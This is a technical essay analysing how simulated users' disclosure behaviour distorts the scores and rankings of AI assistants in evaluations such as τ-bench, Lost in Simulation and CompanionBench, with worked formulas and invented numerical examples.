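These events can affect an elicitation score. Suppose a shopper tells two assistants "chocolate's fine". The first buys a chocolate powder that meets the shopper's other three requirements. The second ignores the remark and buys a strawberry powder that also meets those three. The first assistant scores 0.75 against the four entries on the card, and the second scores 1.

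If the shopper contradicted its card, the first assistant loses a quarter of its score for relying on the only answer it received. The second may have guessed. If the shopper forgot an earlier request, keeping to strawberry is easier to defend, but a careful assistant would ask, "You wanted strawberry earlier. Has that changed?" Asking uses a turn, and the simulated user might confirm the wrong flavour.

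If the shopper knowingly accepted chocolate, comparing the purchase with the card gives a score of 0.75, while asking the shopper whether it is satisfied might give full marks. Mehri and colleagues give the example of a customer who accepts a refund in store credit against its own instructions. The assistant could fail for issuing a refund that the customer had agreed to. *ACCORD* therefore tests whether its simulated user points out violated preferences.

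If the shopper changed its mind to save $14, scoring against the fixed card penalises the assistant for useful advice. A fairer scorer would update the card's flavour entry when the shopper revises its preference for a reason, but someone would have to apply the test for a revision to every conversation.

Even without a simulator error, a test can reward an assistant for ignoring the user. In one travel task in *PersonaChatBench*, Gemini 3.7 Flash booked a rental car although the user had asked to keep the choice provisional. It got full marks for the task and none for meeting the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation before booking and got full marks on both. In another travel task, GPT-6 Luna postponed a choice as the user wished and got full marks for meeting the user's needs but none for the task.

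That test scores a need only after the user has expressed it. If a simulated user forgets to mention a need, the assistant isn't penalised for it, but also never has to handle one that might have lowered its score.

User errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. The audit in *τ²-Bench* separates errors that prevent success from those that don't, so it would not distinguish an error that made the task easier from a harmless one. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, labels serious errors by whether they helped or hindered the assistant. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, screens for user errors that could corrupt the result, such as requesting extra changes or repeating a request the assistant has already fulfilled.

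### Why one run is not enough

A single conversation can easily miss an occasional error. Suppose our simulated shopper abandons strawberry in 20% of runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one run, 59% for four and 89% for ten. If the assistant always follows the shopper's latest statement and gets everything else right, it scores 1 in most runs and 0.75 in the others, for an average of 0.95. With one run per assistant, a developer could mistake this variation for a difference in skill.

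Some inconsistencies are visible only when runs are compared. For example, the simulated traveller in Mumbai described different tastes to two assistants, and each answer seemed reasonable on its own.

*τ²-Bench* runs every task four times and reports pass^k, the estimated chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

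where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 0.5 and pass^4 is 0. The scores in *τ²-Bench* fell as k rose, which can only happen if some tasks succeeded in one run and failed in another. The researchers had set both models to a temperature of 0, so even the lowest setting doesn't remove the need for repeated runs.

Pass^k can fall because either the assistant or the simulated user is inconsistent. To test the user alone, a developer can send it the same scripted questions in every run and compare its answers. Repeating the script with the assistant's replies worded differently is also useful, because a simulated user may be consistent when the assistant restates everything but not when it is terse.

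Human data for this comparison are harder to collect because people remember their earlier answers, and using a new participant for each run mixes one person's inconsistency with differences between people.

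## How disclosure behaviour raises or lowers elicitation scores

An assistant can score differently with a simulated user than with people, even if the simulated user behaves the same way in every run. Simple arithmetic shows how large this error can be and when it changes which assistant scores higher.

### A model of the score

An assistant learns a hidden preference if the user volunteers it, or if the assistant asks and the user answers. Let v be the chance that the user volunteers a given preference, a the chance that the assistant asks about it if the user doesn't, and d the chance that the user states it when asked. The expected share of preferences found is

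v + (1 − v) × a × d

Here d is one minus the missed disclosure rate from the earlier list of measures. v is a share of all hidden preferences, unlike the share volunteered in that list, which is a percentage of the disclosed ones.

The numbers in the next few examples are invented. Suppose people volunteer 20% of their preferences and state 70% of the others if asked. A thorough assistant asks about 80% of the preferences people haven't volunteered, and a hasty one asks about 30%. Out of 100 preferences, people volunteer 20. The thorough assistant asks about 64 of the remaining 80 and gets answers on 44.8, which brings the total to 64.8 and its score to 0.648. The hasty assistant asks about 24, gets answers on 16.8 and scores 0.368.

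If we replace the people with a simulated user that volunteers 60% of its preferences and always answers questions, the thorough assistant scores 0.92 and the hasty one 0.72. Both scores rise, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.28 to 0.20. The hasty assistant's score almost doubles, even though its questions are no better.

The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| User | v | d | Thorough | Hasty | Gap |
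|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.368 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers more | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.824 | 0.684 | 0.14 |
| Always answers | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Volunteers more and always answers | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Never volunteers, always answers | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The gap between two assistants' elicitation scores equals (1 − v) × d × the difference in a, where v is the probability that the user volunteers a hidden preference, d is the probability that the user discloses it when asked, and a is the probability that the assistant asks about it. Scores rise when users volunteer or answer more often, but more volunteering narrows the gap while more answering widens it. If volunteering rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, a developer needs about three times as many hidden preferences to tell the two assistants apart with the same confidence.

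The last row resembles the simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. Compared with the people in the table, such a strict user lowers the hasty assistant's score and raises the thorough one's. An assistant that asks about 45% of the preferences would score the same with either.

A developer can also use the formula to work out how much the assistant asked from the score it got. If a simulated user has v = 0.6 and d = 1, a score of 0.92 implies that the assistant asked about 80% of the remaining preferences. With that 80% and the values of v and d for people, the formula predicts a score of 0.648. The prediction needs checking with people because it assumes that the assistant asks them as many questions as it asks the simulator.

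### When one missing preference means failure

Some tests count a conversation as a success only if the assistant satisfies every hidden preference. With four independent preferences, the chance of finding them all is the expected share found, raised to the fourth power. With people, this chance is 18% for the thorough assistant and 2% for the hasty one, compared with 72% and 27% with the talkative simulated user.

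Over-disclosure now widens the gap between the two assistants from 16 points to 45, because both almost always failed with real people. The same simulated user can therefore make two assistants look more alike under one scoring method and less alike under another. These figures are only a rough guide, because people don't disclose each preference independently, and a talkative person tends to volunteer several.

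### Why early disclosure is worth more

The formula also doesn't account for when the shopper discloses preferences. Suppose a shopper has five preferences and the assistant has time for three questions, each about one preference. If the shopper always answers but volunteers nothing, the assistant learns three of the five. If the shopper volunteers two in the opening message, the assistant can ask about the other three and learn all five.

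If the shopper instead mentions two preferences at the end, the assistant may already have asked about them, so it learns between three and five preferences in total. Volunteering preferences early can therefore raise a score even when the total amount volunteered is realistic, and the effect is largest in tests that allow few turns.

### Unformed preferences and lucky guesses

No question can draw out a preference that the user doesn't have yet. Let u be the share of preferences that are unformed at the start, e the chance that the assistant shows or mentions the relevant option, and r the chance that the user then recognises the preference and states it. The share found becomes

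(1 − u) × [v + (1 − v) × a × d] + u × e × r

Suppose the thorough assistant asks many questions but shows few products, so e is 0.1. The hasty one quickly shows a varied selection, so e is 0.6. *ACCORD*'s simulated shopper revealed a triggered preference in 78% of the cases where it should have, so let r be 0.8. If a quarter of the preferences are unformed, the thorough assistant scores 0.506 and the hasty one 0.396. If half are unformed, the hasty assistant scores higher, at 0.424 to the thorough one's 0.364.

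With these numbers, the ranking changes once about 41% of preferences are unformed. If every preference on a test's card is something the user can state when asked, u is zero and the second assistant gets no credit for its selection. Unformed preferences may well be that common when people buy something unfamiliar, but no study described so far has measured their share.

Tests that score the final result also reward lucky guesses. If F is the share of preferences an assistant discovers and g is the chance of satisfying an undiscovered one by luck, the score is F + (1 − F) × g. Guessing raises every score and multiplies the gap between two assistants by 1 − g. If half of all undiscovered preferences are satisfied by luck, the thorough and hasty assistants score 0.824 and 0.684 with people, the same scores they would get without lucky guesses if people volunteered 60% of their preferences.

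Pranav M R and colleagues measured guessing directly by having their assistants describe an image without asking questions. The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details this way, and 27.7% when it asked one question per hidden detail. The assistant trained with a patient simulated user recovered 13.6% without questions and 78.2% with them.

If the guessing rate stays the same throughout a conversation, the untrained assistant found about 15% of the details by asking, and the trained one about 75%. Lucky guesses then make up nearly half of the untrained assistant's score but less than 5% of the trained one's. The rate probably doesn't stay quite the same, because each answer makes other details easier to guess. For example, an assistant that hears "plant-based" can guess that the shopper avoids dairy.

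### How literal matching can reverse a ranking

If v and d are the same for two assistants, the one that asks about more preferences always scores higher, whatever the values of v and d. This is reassuring for developers who only want a ranking, but d often depends on the type of question, so it may differ between assistants that ask different types.

Suppose one assistant asks broad questions ("what do you usually eat?") that together cover 90% of the preferences users don't volunteer. Another asks narrow questions ("must it be dairy-free?") that cover 50%. People volunteer 20% of their preferences. Of the rest, they state 60% of those covered by a broad question and 90% of those named in a narrow one. The two kinds of simulated user in the table also volunteer 20%, so only their answers to questions differ. These numbers are also invented.

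| User | d, broad | d, narrow | Broad assistant | Narrow assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.560 |
| Literal matching | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.600 |
| Answers anything related | 1 | 1 | 0.920 | 0.600 |

The broad assistant does slightly better than the narrow one with people but much worse under literal matching, so a developer relying on literal matching would choose the wrong assistant. Testing with the generous user gives the right ranking but greatly exaggerates the broad assistant's lead. When the narrow assistant gets an answer every time, the broad assistant needs answers on at least 56% of the preferences it covers to stay ahead.

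A simulated user's rule for answering compound questions could have a similar effect. A question about budget, flavour and dietary needs should get three answers from the simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, but only one from the simulated user that Pranav M R and colleagues wrote. An assistant that relies on compound questions could therefore score above other assistants in one test and below them in the other, even if it behaves the same way in both.

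The assistant can also affect how likely a user is to volunteer a preference. In *UserBench*, Qwen3-8B learned more preferences than GPT-4o because its conversations stalled more often.

### Success rates in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* compares simulated users with people on retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout. When only the model playing the customer changed, the assistant's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 67.8% with GPT-4o as the customer and 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The standard deviations over three runs were between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so part of the nine-point range could be chance.

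For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each person did four tasks.

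The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans and 50.0% of those with the simulated customer. This 4.8-point difference is smaller than the gap of up to 14 points in the other τ-bench study, but that study used a different assistant and many more tasks.

Success also varied between groups. The table covers all ages for the two American groups, but only ages 18 to 34 for the other countries. The last column shows the calibration error, which is explained below.

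| Participants | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Americans, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A simulator that matched the average American would have overestimated success for one group by several points. The groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between them.

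Simulated customers wrote messages about as long as those of human customers (13.4 words per turn, compared with 12.6 and 12.4 for the two American groups) and took a similar number of turns. The clearest differences were in manner. Simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked about twice as many questions, but none of these figures measures disclosure.

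Customers who give incomplete details may cause argument errors, in which the assistant takes the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong size. These errors occurred in 32.2% of simulated conversations, 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An assistant could also make such an error by misreading a complete request.

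### Calibration error

Tests with simulated users can give the same average success rate as tests with people because errors on hard and easy tasks cancel out. Suppose a test has equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. With simulated users, an assistant succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones. With people, it succeeds on 40% of the hard tasks and 60% of the easy ones. Both averages are 50%, but the simulated score is 20 points too low on hard tasks and 20 points too high on easy ones.

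Expected calibration error avoids this cancellation. Researchers sort tasks by difficulty, take the absolute difference between simulated and human success at each level, and average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more conversations. In this example it is

0.5 × |20 − 40| + 0.5 × |80 − 60| = 20 points

A simulator that was 20 points too high on both kinds of task would get the same result, so the error doesn't show whether a simulator raises or lowers scores.

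*Lost in Simulation* reports an error of 15.1 points for American participants, although the average success rates were 4.8 points apart. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs.

The first of these differences is probably exaggerated. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because all five simulated runs had failed, but a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. If they had run those tasks again with the same simulated customer, some would probably have succeeded. This selection effect is less likely to explain the 39.0%. GPT-4o's success rate over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so repeated runs would tend to move the 60% group towards that figure, although the group contains only three tasks.

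The researchers also told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks changed difficulty level, which the researchers take as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. Chance could explain much of that change. Even with an identical prompt, a task with a true success rate of 50% would have about a 75% chance of getting a different result in a second set of five runs. Rerunning the tasks with the original prompt would have shown how much change to expect from chance.

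The success gaps Zhou and colleagues reported in the other τ-bench study are also calibration errors. Their definition of difficulty is more stable because it averages each task's success rate over all their simulators. Separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points in that study, so an error of about that size reflects ordinary variation between people and tasks. GPT-5.1's error as a simulated customer was 17.2 points, about twice as large. *Lost in Simulation* has no such baseline, so it is hard to say how much of its 15.1-point error comes from the simulator.

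### Evidence on rankings

Both studies compared people and simulators using one assistant, so they can't show whether simulators rank assistants in the right order. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested rankings in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), using tasks where people and AI agents had made things like web apps, games and automated workflows. A simulated user replayed each person's part with a new agent, while the researchers introduced one fault at a time.

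The ten faults included front-loading and favouritism. For favouritism, the researchers told the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing methods for evaluating simulators detected it. Those methods compare the simulated user's messages with real users' messages or check that the simulated user keeps to its task, and a biased user can pass both checks.

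Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users. This fits the model above. A simulator can volunteer too much information and still rank agents correctly if it treats them all alike, but a small difference in how it responds to two agents can reverse their order. However, the researchers developed the most human-like simulator themselves and measured its likeness with their own method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

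Rankings can also change with the disclosure rule alone, as *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports for companion chatbots.

### Training with simulated users, testing with people

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B only with simulated users, rewarding it for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description. They then ran a preregistered study to test whether real people also got better results.

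Each of the 76 participants tried to reproduce six photographs, three with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one, in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. After the questions, the assistant wrote a description for the image generator. All participants could earn a bonus, which they were told depended on how closely their images matched the photographs.

To measure the match, the researchers used a Google model to convert each text and image into a vector (a list of numbers) and compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The gain is how much closer the final description or image was to the target than the participant's first request was.

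| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the description's similarity | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in the image's similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words of questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Seconds taken | 533.7 | 439.9 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled both gains, and people answered fewer questions and finished sooner. But its questions and people's answers were longer.

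The researchers emphasise differences adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions answered, which were 0.0337 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237). Adjusting for the number of questions is debatable, because people chose when to stop and stopped earlier with the trained assistant. The unadjusted differences, 0.017 and 0.0075, are smaller but simpler to interpret, and they are also statistically significant. The study didn't ask participants whether they liked their images better, so neither set of differences measures that.

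Tests with simulated users had predicted the right winner but a much larger margin. When a patient simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, training improved description similarity by 0.157 and image similarity by 0.050, about nine and seven times the unadjusted differences with people. Disclosure isn't the only possible reason for the larger margin. Participants opened with a median of 74 words, so they had probably left less out, and they answered about three questions, while the simulated user answered eight or nine.

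The simulated users also failed to predict when people would stop. The impatient simulated user stopped at a random point, regardless of how much it had disclosed. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have told the assistant enough, which would explain why they answered fewer questions from the better assistant. Training an assistant with the impatient user also brought no clear benefit. When tested with impatient simulated users, that assistant recovered 65.9% of hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with the patient user.

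Training with a simulated user can improve an assistant's score with real people even if the simulated user discloses preferences unrealistically. Suppose training raises the share of preferences an assistant asks about from 30% to 80%. Its score rises by 0.50 with the simulated user that never volunteers preferences and always answers questions, and by 0.28 with the people in the first table. The improvement with people would disappear only if they didn't answer the kind of question that had worked on the simulated user.

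In this study, people did answer the assistant's questions. After training, the assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition", and people replied in longer sentences and hedged less. The simulated user had also revealed most of its details when asked about a topic, so it may have resembled real people in the respect that mattered most for training. The study can't confirm this, because it counted the words in people's answers, not the preferences they revealed.

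The task also suited a simulated user with a fixed card, because participants could find all the answers in the photograph and had no reason to hide them. The researchers acknowledge that preferences are often uncertain or changing. An assistant trained this way might keep asking a first-time buyer about pack size when it should show them some tubs.

The study compared the trained small model with its untrained version, so it shows that training with this simulated user was better than no training. To find out whether realistic disclosure matters, researchers could train otherwise identical assistants with simulated users that follow different disclosure rules, then test each assistant with people. If all the assistants helped people equally, a developer could train with whichever rule was cheapest, but that rule could still give misleading scores when used in a test.

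## Making simulated users disclose more like people

Developers have tried to make simulated users disclose more realistically by rewriting the simulated user's prompt, checking its messages before the assistant receives them, tying disclosure to how the assistant behaves, or training a model on what real users wrote. The later methods in this list take more work, and developers can combine the four methods.

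### Asking for gradual disclosure

The easiest fix to try is a new prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested one on 50 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5-mini as the customer. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table compares this prompt with the standard one on the same tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
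|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Overall similarity to people (out of 100) | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt brought front-loading and politeness about halfway to the human level, but it doubled expressions of uncertainty and moved success rates further from those seen with people. Zhou and colleagues say this small experiment shows only that improving some behaviours can make others worse, not that prompting can't work.

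The fall in overall similarity is weak evidence about how disclosure changed. The overall score also averages in style, reactions to errors and success rates, and the last two account for nearly all of the drop. The score for reactions fell from 73.6 to 50.1, partly because the share of turns showing emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. On the similarity scale described earlier, that small change lowers the match on emotion from 100 to 70. The score for front-loading rose from 85.3 to 91.4.

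The higher calibration error is more worrying because it concerns the assistant's success. But with 50 tasks across five difficulty levels, each level has only about ten, so chance may explain some of the rise. The prompt also asked for six changes at once, so a developer who cares only about disclosure could ask for that change alone and check whether success rates still move away from the human ones.

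### Instructions that models exaggerate

One problem with prompting is that models exaggerate the behavior the prompt asks for. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this directive amplification. Some τ-bench cards include instructions for how the customer should behave, such as "You are extremely distraught". Given this instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o said only that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters.

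Behavioural instructions to the simulated user can change the assistant's score. When the researchers removed them from the retail cards, the assistant's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it rose with all six models they tried as the customer. An instruction to be "reticent" might similarly make one model withhold its budget until asked and another refuse to give it at all. But models don't always exaggerate the trait they are told to show. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to act frustrated, it showed less emotion.

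Zhu and colleagues based the instructions for simulated users on real people instead of inventing them. GPT-4o read the conversations of about 7,300 WildChat users and wrote a profile of each user. A profile has up to 15 instructions, each with quotations that show how strongly to follow it. For example, one instruction is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, and its quotation is from a user who wrote "share 10 more". The profiles can also describe how many requests a user puts in each message, which distinguishes users who make many requests at once ("front-loaders") from those who spread them over several messages ("drip-feeders").

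In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o played the user in new versions of 600 real conversations, once with only a description of the user's goal and once with the profile as well. GPT-4o also judged whether each simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Adding the profile raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. The match rate for how users share information and ask questions, the respect closest to disclosure, rose from 7.7% to 36.0%.

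That is a large improvement, but the simulated user still failed to match in almost two thirds of cases. The test was also easier than it may appear, because the researchers removed quotations from the conversation being tested but kept the instructions written from it. In 150 of the 600 cases, the profile was based on that conversation alone, so GPT-4o was working from notes on the same conversation it was imitating.

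When Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned the profiles to τ-bench tasks, the average success rate fell from 48.3% to 45.1% in airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% in retail. The change in retail ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 5.7, depending on which model played the customer. They interpret the lower averages as realistic difficulty, but no people did these tasks with the same assistant for comparison.

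Some of the failures look like simulator errors. In one airline task, the simulated customer named two reservations to cancel when it had no profile. With a terse profile, it asked the assistant to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the assistant cancelled four. A real person would probably remember which trips they wanted to keep, though a terse one might make the same mistake. The prompt had given the profile the "HIGHEST priority", so the model may have put the terse style ahead of the task.

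Developers can write profiles without training a model, and those with logs of their own users could base the profiles on the people the assistant will serve. Those people may differ from WildChat's users, who are mostly young and well educated. They may also disclose different amounts, because it is harder to leave an order number out of a refund request than to leave a detail out of a chat about history.

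### Checking each message before it is sent

The model may not follow its prompt, so some developers add a checker that reads each message from the simulated user and blocks any that break the rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one in *Why Bother Me Again?*, which tests whether assistants remember how each user likes to be helped, such as how much explanation they want or whether the assistant should ask before acting.

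Each session leads up to a point where the assistant must choose between ways of helping. If the user stated a preference just before that point, the assistant wouldn't need its memory. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user. Fixed rules and a second model, Gemma 4 31B, check every message and block any that names one of the test's preference settings or reveals information too early, when the assistant should have to ask for it. The user can still show a preference by reacting to what the assistant does.

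The checks seem to have worked. Claude Opus 5.5 later audited simulated users' sentences from the reported runs and found no leaks. Using another company's model was sensible because Google made both Gemini and Gemma, which may miss the same things. Two human annotators also read a sample of the users' reactions and agreed that 99.3% of them conveyed the preference.

A similar checker in *ACCORD* stopped nearly all leaks but often missed cases where the simulated shopper should have disclosed a preference and didn't. These omissions are harder to catch because the checker has to detect that the assistant has just said something that calls for a disclosure. Li and colleagues build each session around one preference and one planned choice, which probably makes such moments easier to recognise.

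A checker can enforce its rule perfectly and still leave simulated users unlike real people if the rule forbids things real people say. A real user might begin with "don't keep asking me, just book it", which would spoil a memory test but is useful information for an assistant. In an elicitation test, a checker that blocks everything the assistant didn't ask for stops the simulated user from volunteering anything.

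A less strict design would decide before each conversation which preferences the simulated user may volunteer. If people in a pilot study volunteered 20% of theirs, a program could select each preference with a 20% chance and have the checker allow those. This would match the average rate in the pilot, but it wouldn't account for why people mention some preferences and not others. None of the studies described here has compared this kind of simulated user with people.

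The checker adds at least one model call per message, plus another whenever the simulated user has to try again. Sessions in this test took 10 to 20 minutes, but the assistant may have taken up much of that time because it could make up to 40 calls per user turn. How often the checker blocks a message is worth recording. If it blocks many more with one assistant than with another, the simulated user may be treating the two differently.

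### Letting the assistant earn disclosure

In the repairs so far, what a simulated user reveals depends on the assistant's question or on a fixed description of the user. What real people reveal also depends on how they are treated. The lorry driver, for example, voiced most of his concerns because of his doctor's manner. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a test of companion chatbots, which people talk to for emotional support.

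Each simulated user has a list of things they might say at three depths. In one example, a woman is getting married next year and is terrified. At the surface, she can explain sensibly how she chose her fiancé. At the middle depth, she believes that the burdens of having children fall unfairly on women. At the deepest, she fears that marriage will take away control of her life. According to the list, she withdraws if she is told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it.

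*CompanionBench* shows three possible replies from the chatbot. If it says that the user's fear makes sense because she may be giving up her own say, she opens up. If it says only that this is a lot to carry, she shares a little more, but nothing deeper. If it calls her sweetheart and promises that the couple will be happy, she answers "mm." The last reply sounds the warmest, so a scorer that rewards warmth would miss that it discouraged her from saying more.

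A program called a disclosure gate controls when the simulated user can disclose at each depth. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, a second paper by some of the same researchers, describes the gate's five levels, from 0 to 4. The user can share surface facts at levels 0 and 1, feelings at levels 2 and 3, and their deepest fears only at level 4. Reaching a level permits a disclosure but doesn't require it. The conversation starts at level 0, and each chatbot turn can change the level.

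| What the chatbot does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | Rises to 2, if lower |
| Makes the user feel safe | Rises to 3, if already at 2 |
| Earns deep trust | Rises to 4, if already at 3 |
| Continues in the same supportive way | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1, if higher |
| Judges, lectures or says what makes the user withdraw | Falls by one, and the user becomes guarded |

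The user feels heard after the chatbot accurately reflects their feelings once. They feel safe only if it keeps doing so for at least two exchanges, and they trust it deeply only if it also responds well to something they say at the middle depth. If the chatbot lectures the user, it loses a level of trust and has to earn it back, and the user may still avoid the subject they were about to raise.

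Some of these rules seem unlike human behaviour. At level 4, a lecture lowers the level to 3, where the user can still talk about feelings, but a bland reply lowers it to 1, where the user can't. The paper notes this, but most people would probably forgive "I see" sooner than a lecture. The example above also doesn't quite follow the rules, since the woman seems to reveal her deepest fear as soon as she feels heard.

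### Where the gated behaviour comes from

The researchers ran this program while generating artificial conversations, then trained a model on those conversations together with real ones. During testing, the trained model receives the list and the conditions for disclosing each item, but must infer how far the chatbot has got. A judge model labels the chatbot's turns afterwards, and the program replays them to find disclosures that came too early.

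Training made the simulated user's disclosure depend more on how the chatbot behaved. Liu and colleagues compared how deeply the user disclosed when the chatbot had met the conditions for disclosure ("gates") and when it had violated them. The difference rose from 0.20 before training to 0.66 after.

The second paper found a similar difference. It used a scale from 0, where the chatbot's conduct has no effect, to 1, where every user reaches the middle depth only with a well-behaved chatbot. A model trained only on artificial conversations scored 0.61, one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, and one trained on both scored 0.52. The simulated user therefore learned this dependence on the chatbot's conduct from the artificial conversations, where the researchers had imposed it. It may have learned little from the real conversations because the chatbot was rated as good in only 2.28%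 of those that were rated.

### Testing whether the gate changes rankings

To test whether the gate affects results, the researchers had 12 chatbots talk to different versions of the simulated user. Rerunning the original version with a new random seed moved no chatbot more than one place in the ranking. With a version trained without the explanations of what opens each item, some chatbots moved by up to three places, although none of their scores changed detectably.

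The three-place shift is larger than the one-place shift seen on the rerun, but there was only one rerun, and a second might have moved a chatbot by two places. The result is reasonable evidence that details of a disclosure rule can change the ranking of closely matched systems, but it doesn't show what ranking people would produce.

GPT-5.1, a frontier model prompted to play the user, had a different problem. Scores rose by 0.521 points across all chatbots, but no chatbot moved more than two places in the ranking. The ranking alone would have shown little wrong, but anyone who compared the new scores with old ones would have thought the chatbots had improved.

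The researchers therefore propose two requirements for replacing a simulated user. Chatbot rankings under the old and new versions should correlate at 0.95 or higher, and no chatbot's score should change detectably. Only their largest model with full gate information met both, with a correlation of 0.993. A smaller model with the same training reached 0.853. Both requirements compare a simulated user with its predecessor, so they test whether results stay comparable over time rather than whether they hold for people. The researchers also set the requirements after seeing some of their results.

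### A specification rather than a description

The paper describes its gate as "a specification, not a descriptive model of disclosure between people". It adds that people may disclose more freely to a machine, which would let them skip levels the chatbot is supposed to earn.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Deep disclosures came more often after a gate had opened, as the rules predict, but people didn't clearly disclose more deeply overall to chatbots that opened more gates. An apparent link between the two, found when one judge model labelled both sides of a conversation, shrank to a third of its size and was no longer distinguishable from zero when separate calls labelled each side. In another test, five members of the project team saw real conversations, each with two possible next messages, and had to pick the one a person had written. They picked the simulated user's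 message 37.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the messages apart.

A gate still suits preferences that people withhold for a reason. Our protein-powder shopper might not mention the $45 budget until the assistant explains why it is asking, and might become guarded if the assistant recommends a $60 tub. Those two rules would let a test distinguish a tactful assistant from a pushy one. The strawberry preference needs no gate, because people have no reason to withhold it.

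The rules are easy to write but hard to apply well. The full version needed about 22,000 English conversations for training and a 122-billion-parameter model. A developer can instead put the rules in a prompt. GPT-5.3 followed them that way, but the effect shrank by about two fifths when the researchers removed the explanations from the prompt. Someone also has to label which assistant turns are bland or supportive, and agreement on such labels was only moderate (0.427, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

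### Training on what users wrote

Developers can also train a model to write what real users wrote, hoping it learns when they disclose things. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) made UserLM-8B, discussed earlier, this way in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned when to end the conversation.

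The summaries deliberately leave out details. The researchers found that a model given all the details just repeated them, while they couldn't steer a model given no summary towards a task. The card in an elicitation test is full of details, unlike the summaries UserLM-8B received in training. This difference may explain the model's trouble with τ-bench's instructions and its omissions in the WildChat tasks.

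Starting from a model without assistant training also gave better results than starting from one with it. This is consistent with the view that assistant training causes much of the front-loading.

When UserLM-8B played the user on coding and maths problems, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. In their example, the simulated user describes a coding problem correctly but indirectly, and the assistant fails to solve it. But they don't report a success rate for people on the same problems, so some of the drop could be due to requirements that UserLM-8B left out.

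The measure of gradual disclosure is also weak. It counts how many words in the user's messages also appear in the summary, and a lower overlap gives a better score. A user who disclosed everything in one message, but in different words from the summary, would score well.

Training the 8-billion-parameter version took 227 hours on four graphics processors, and anyone can download it. The newer UserLM-2.0 is better for most elicitation tests because it leaves out less of the task.

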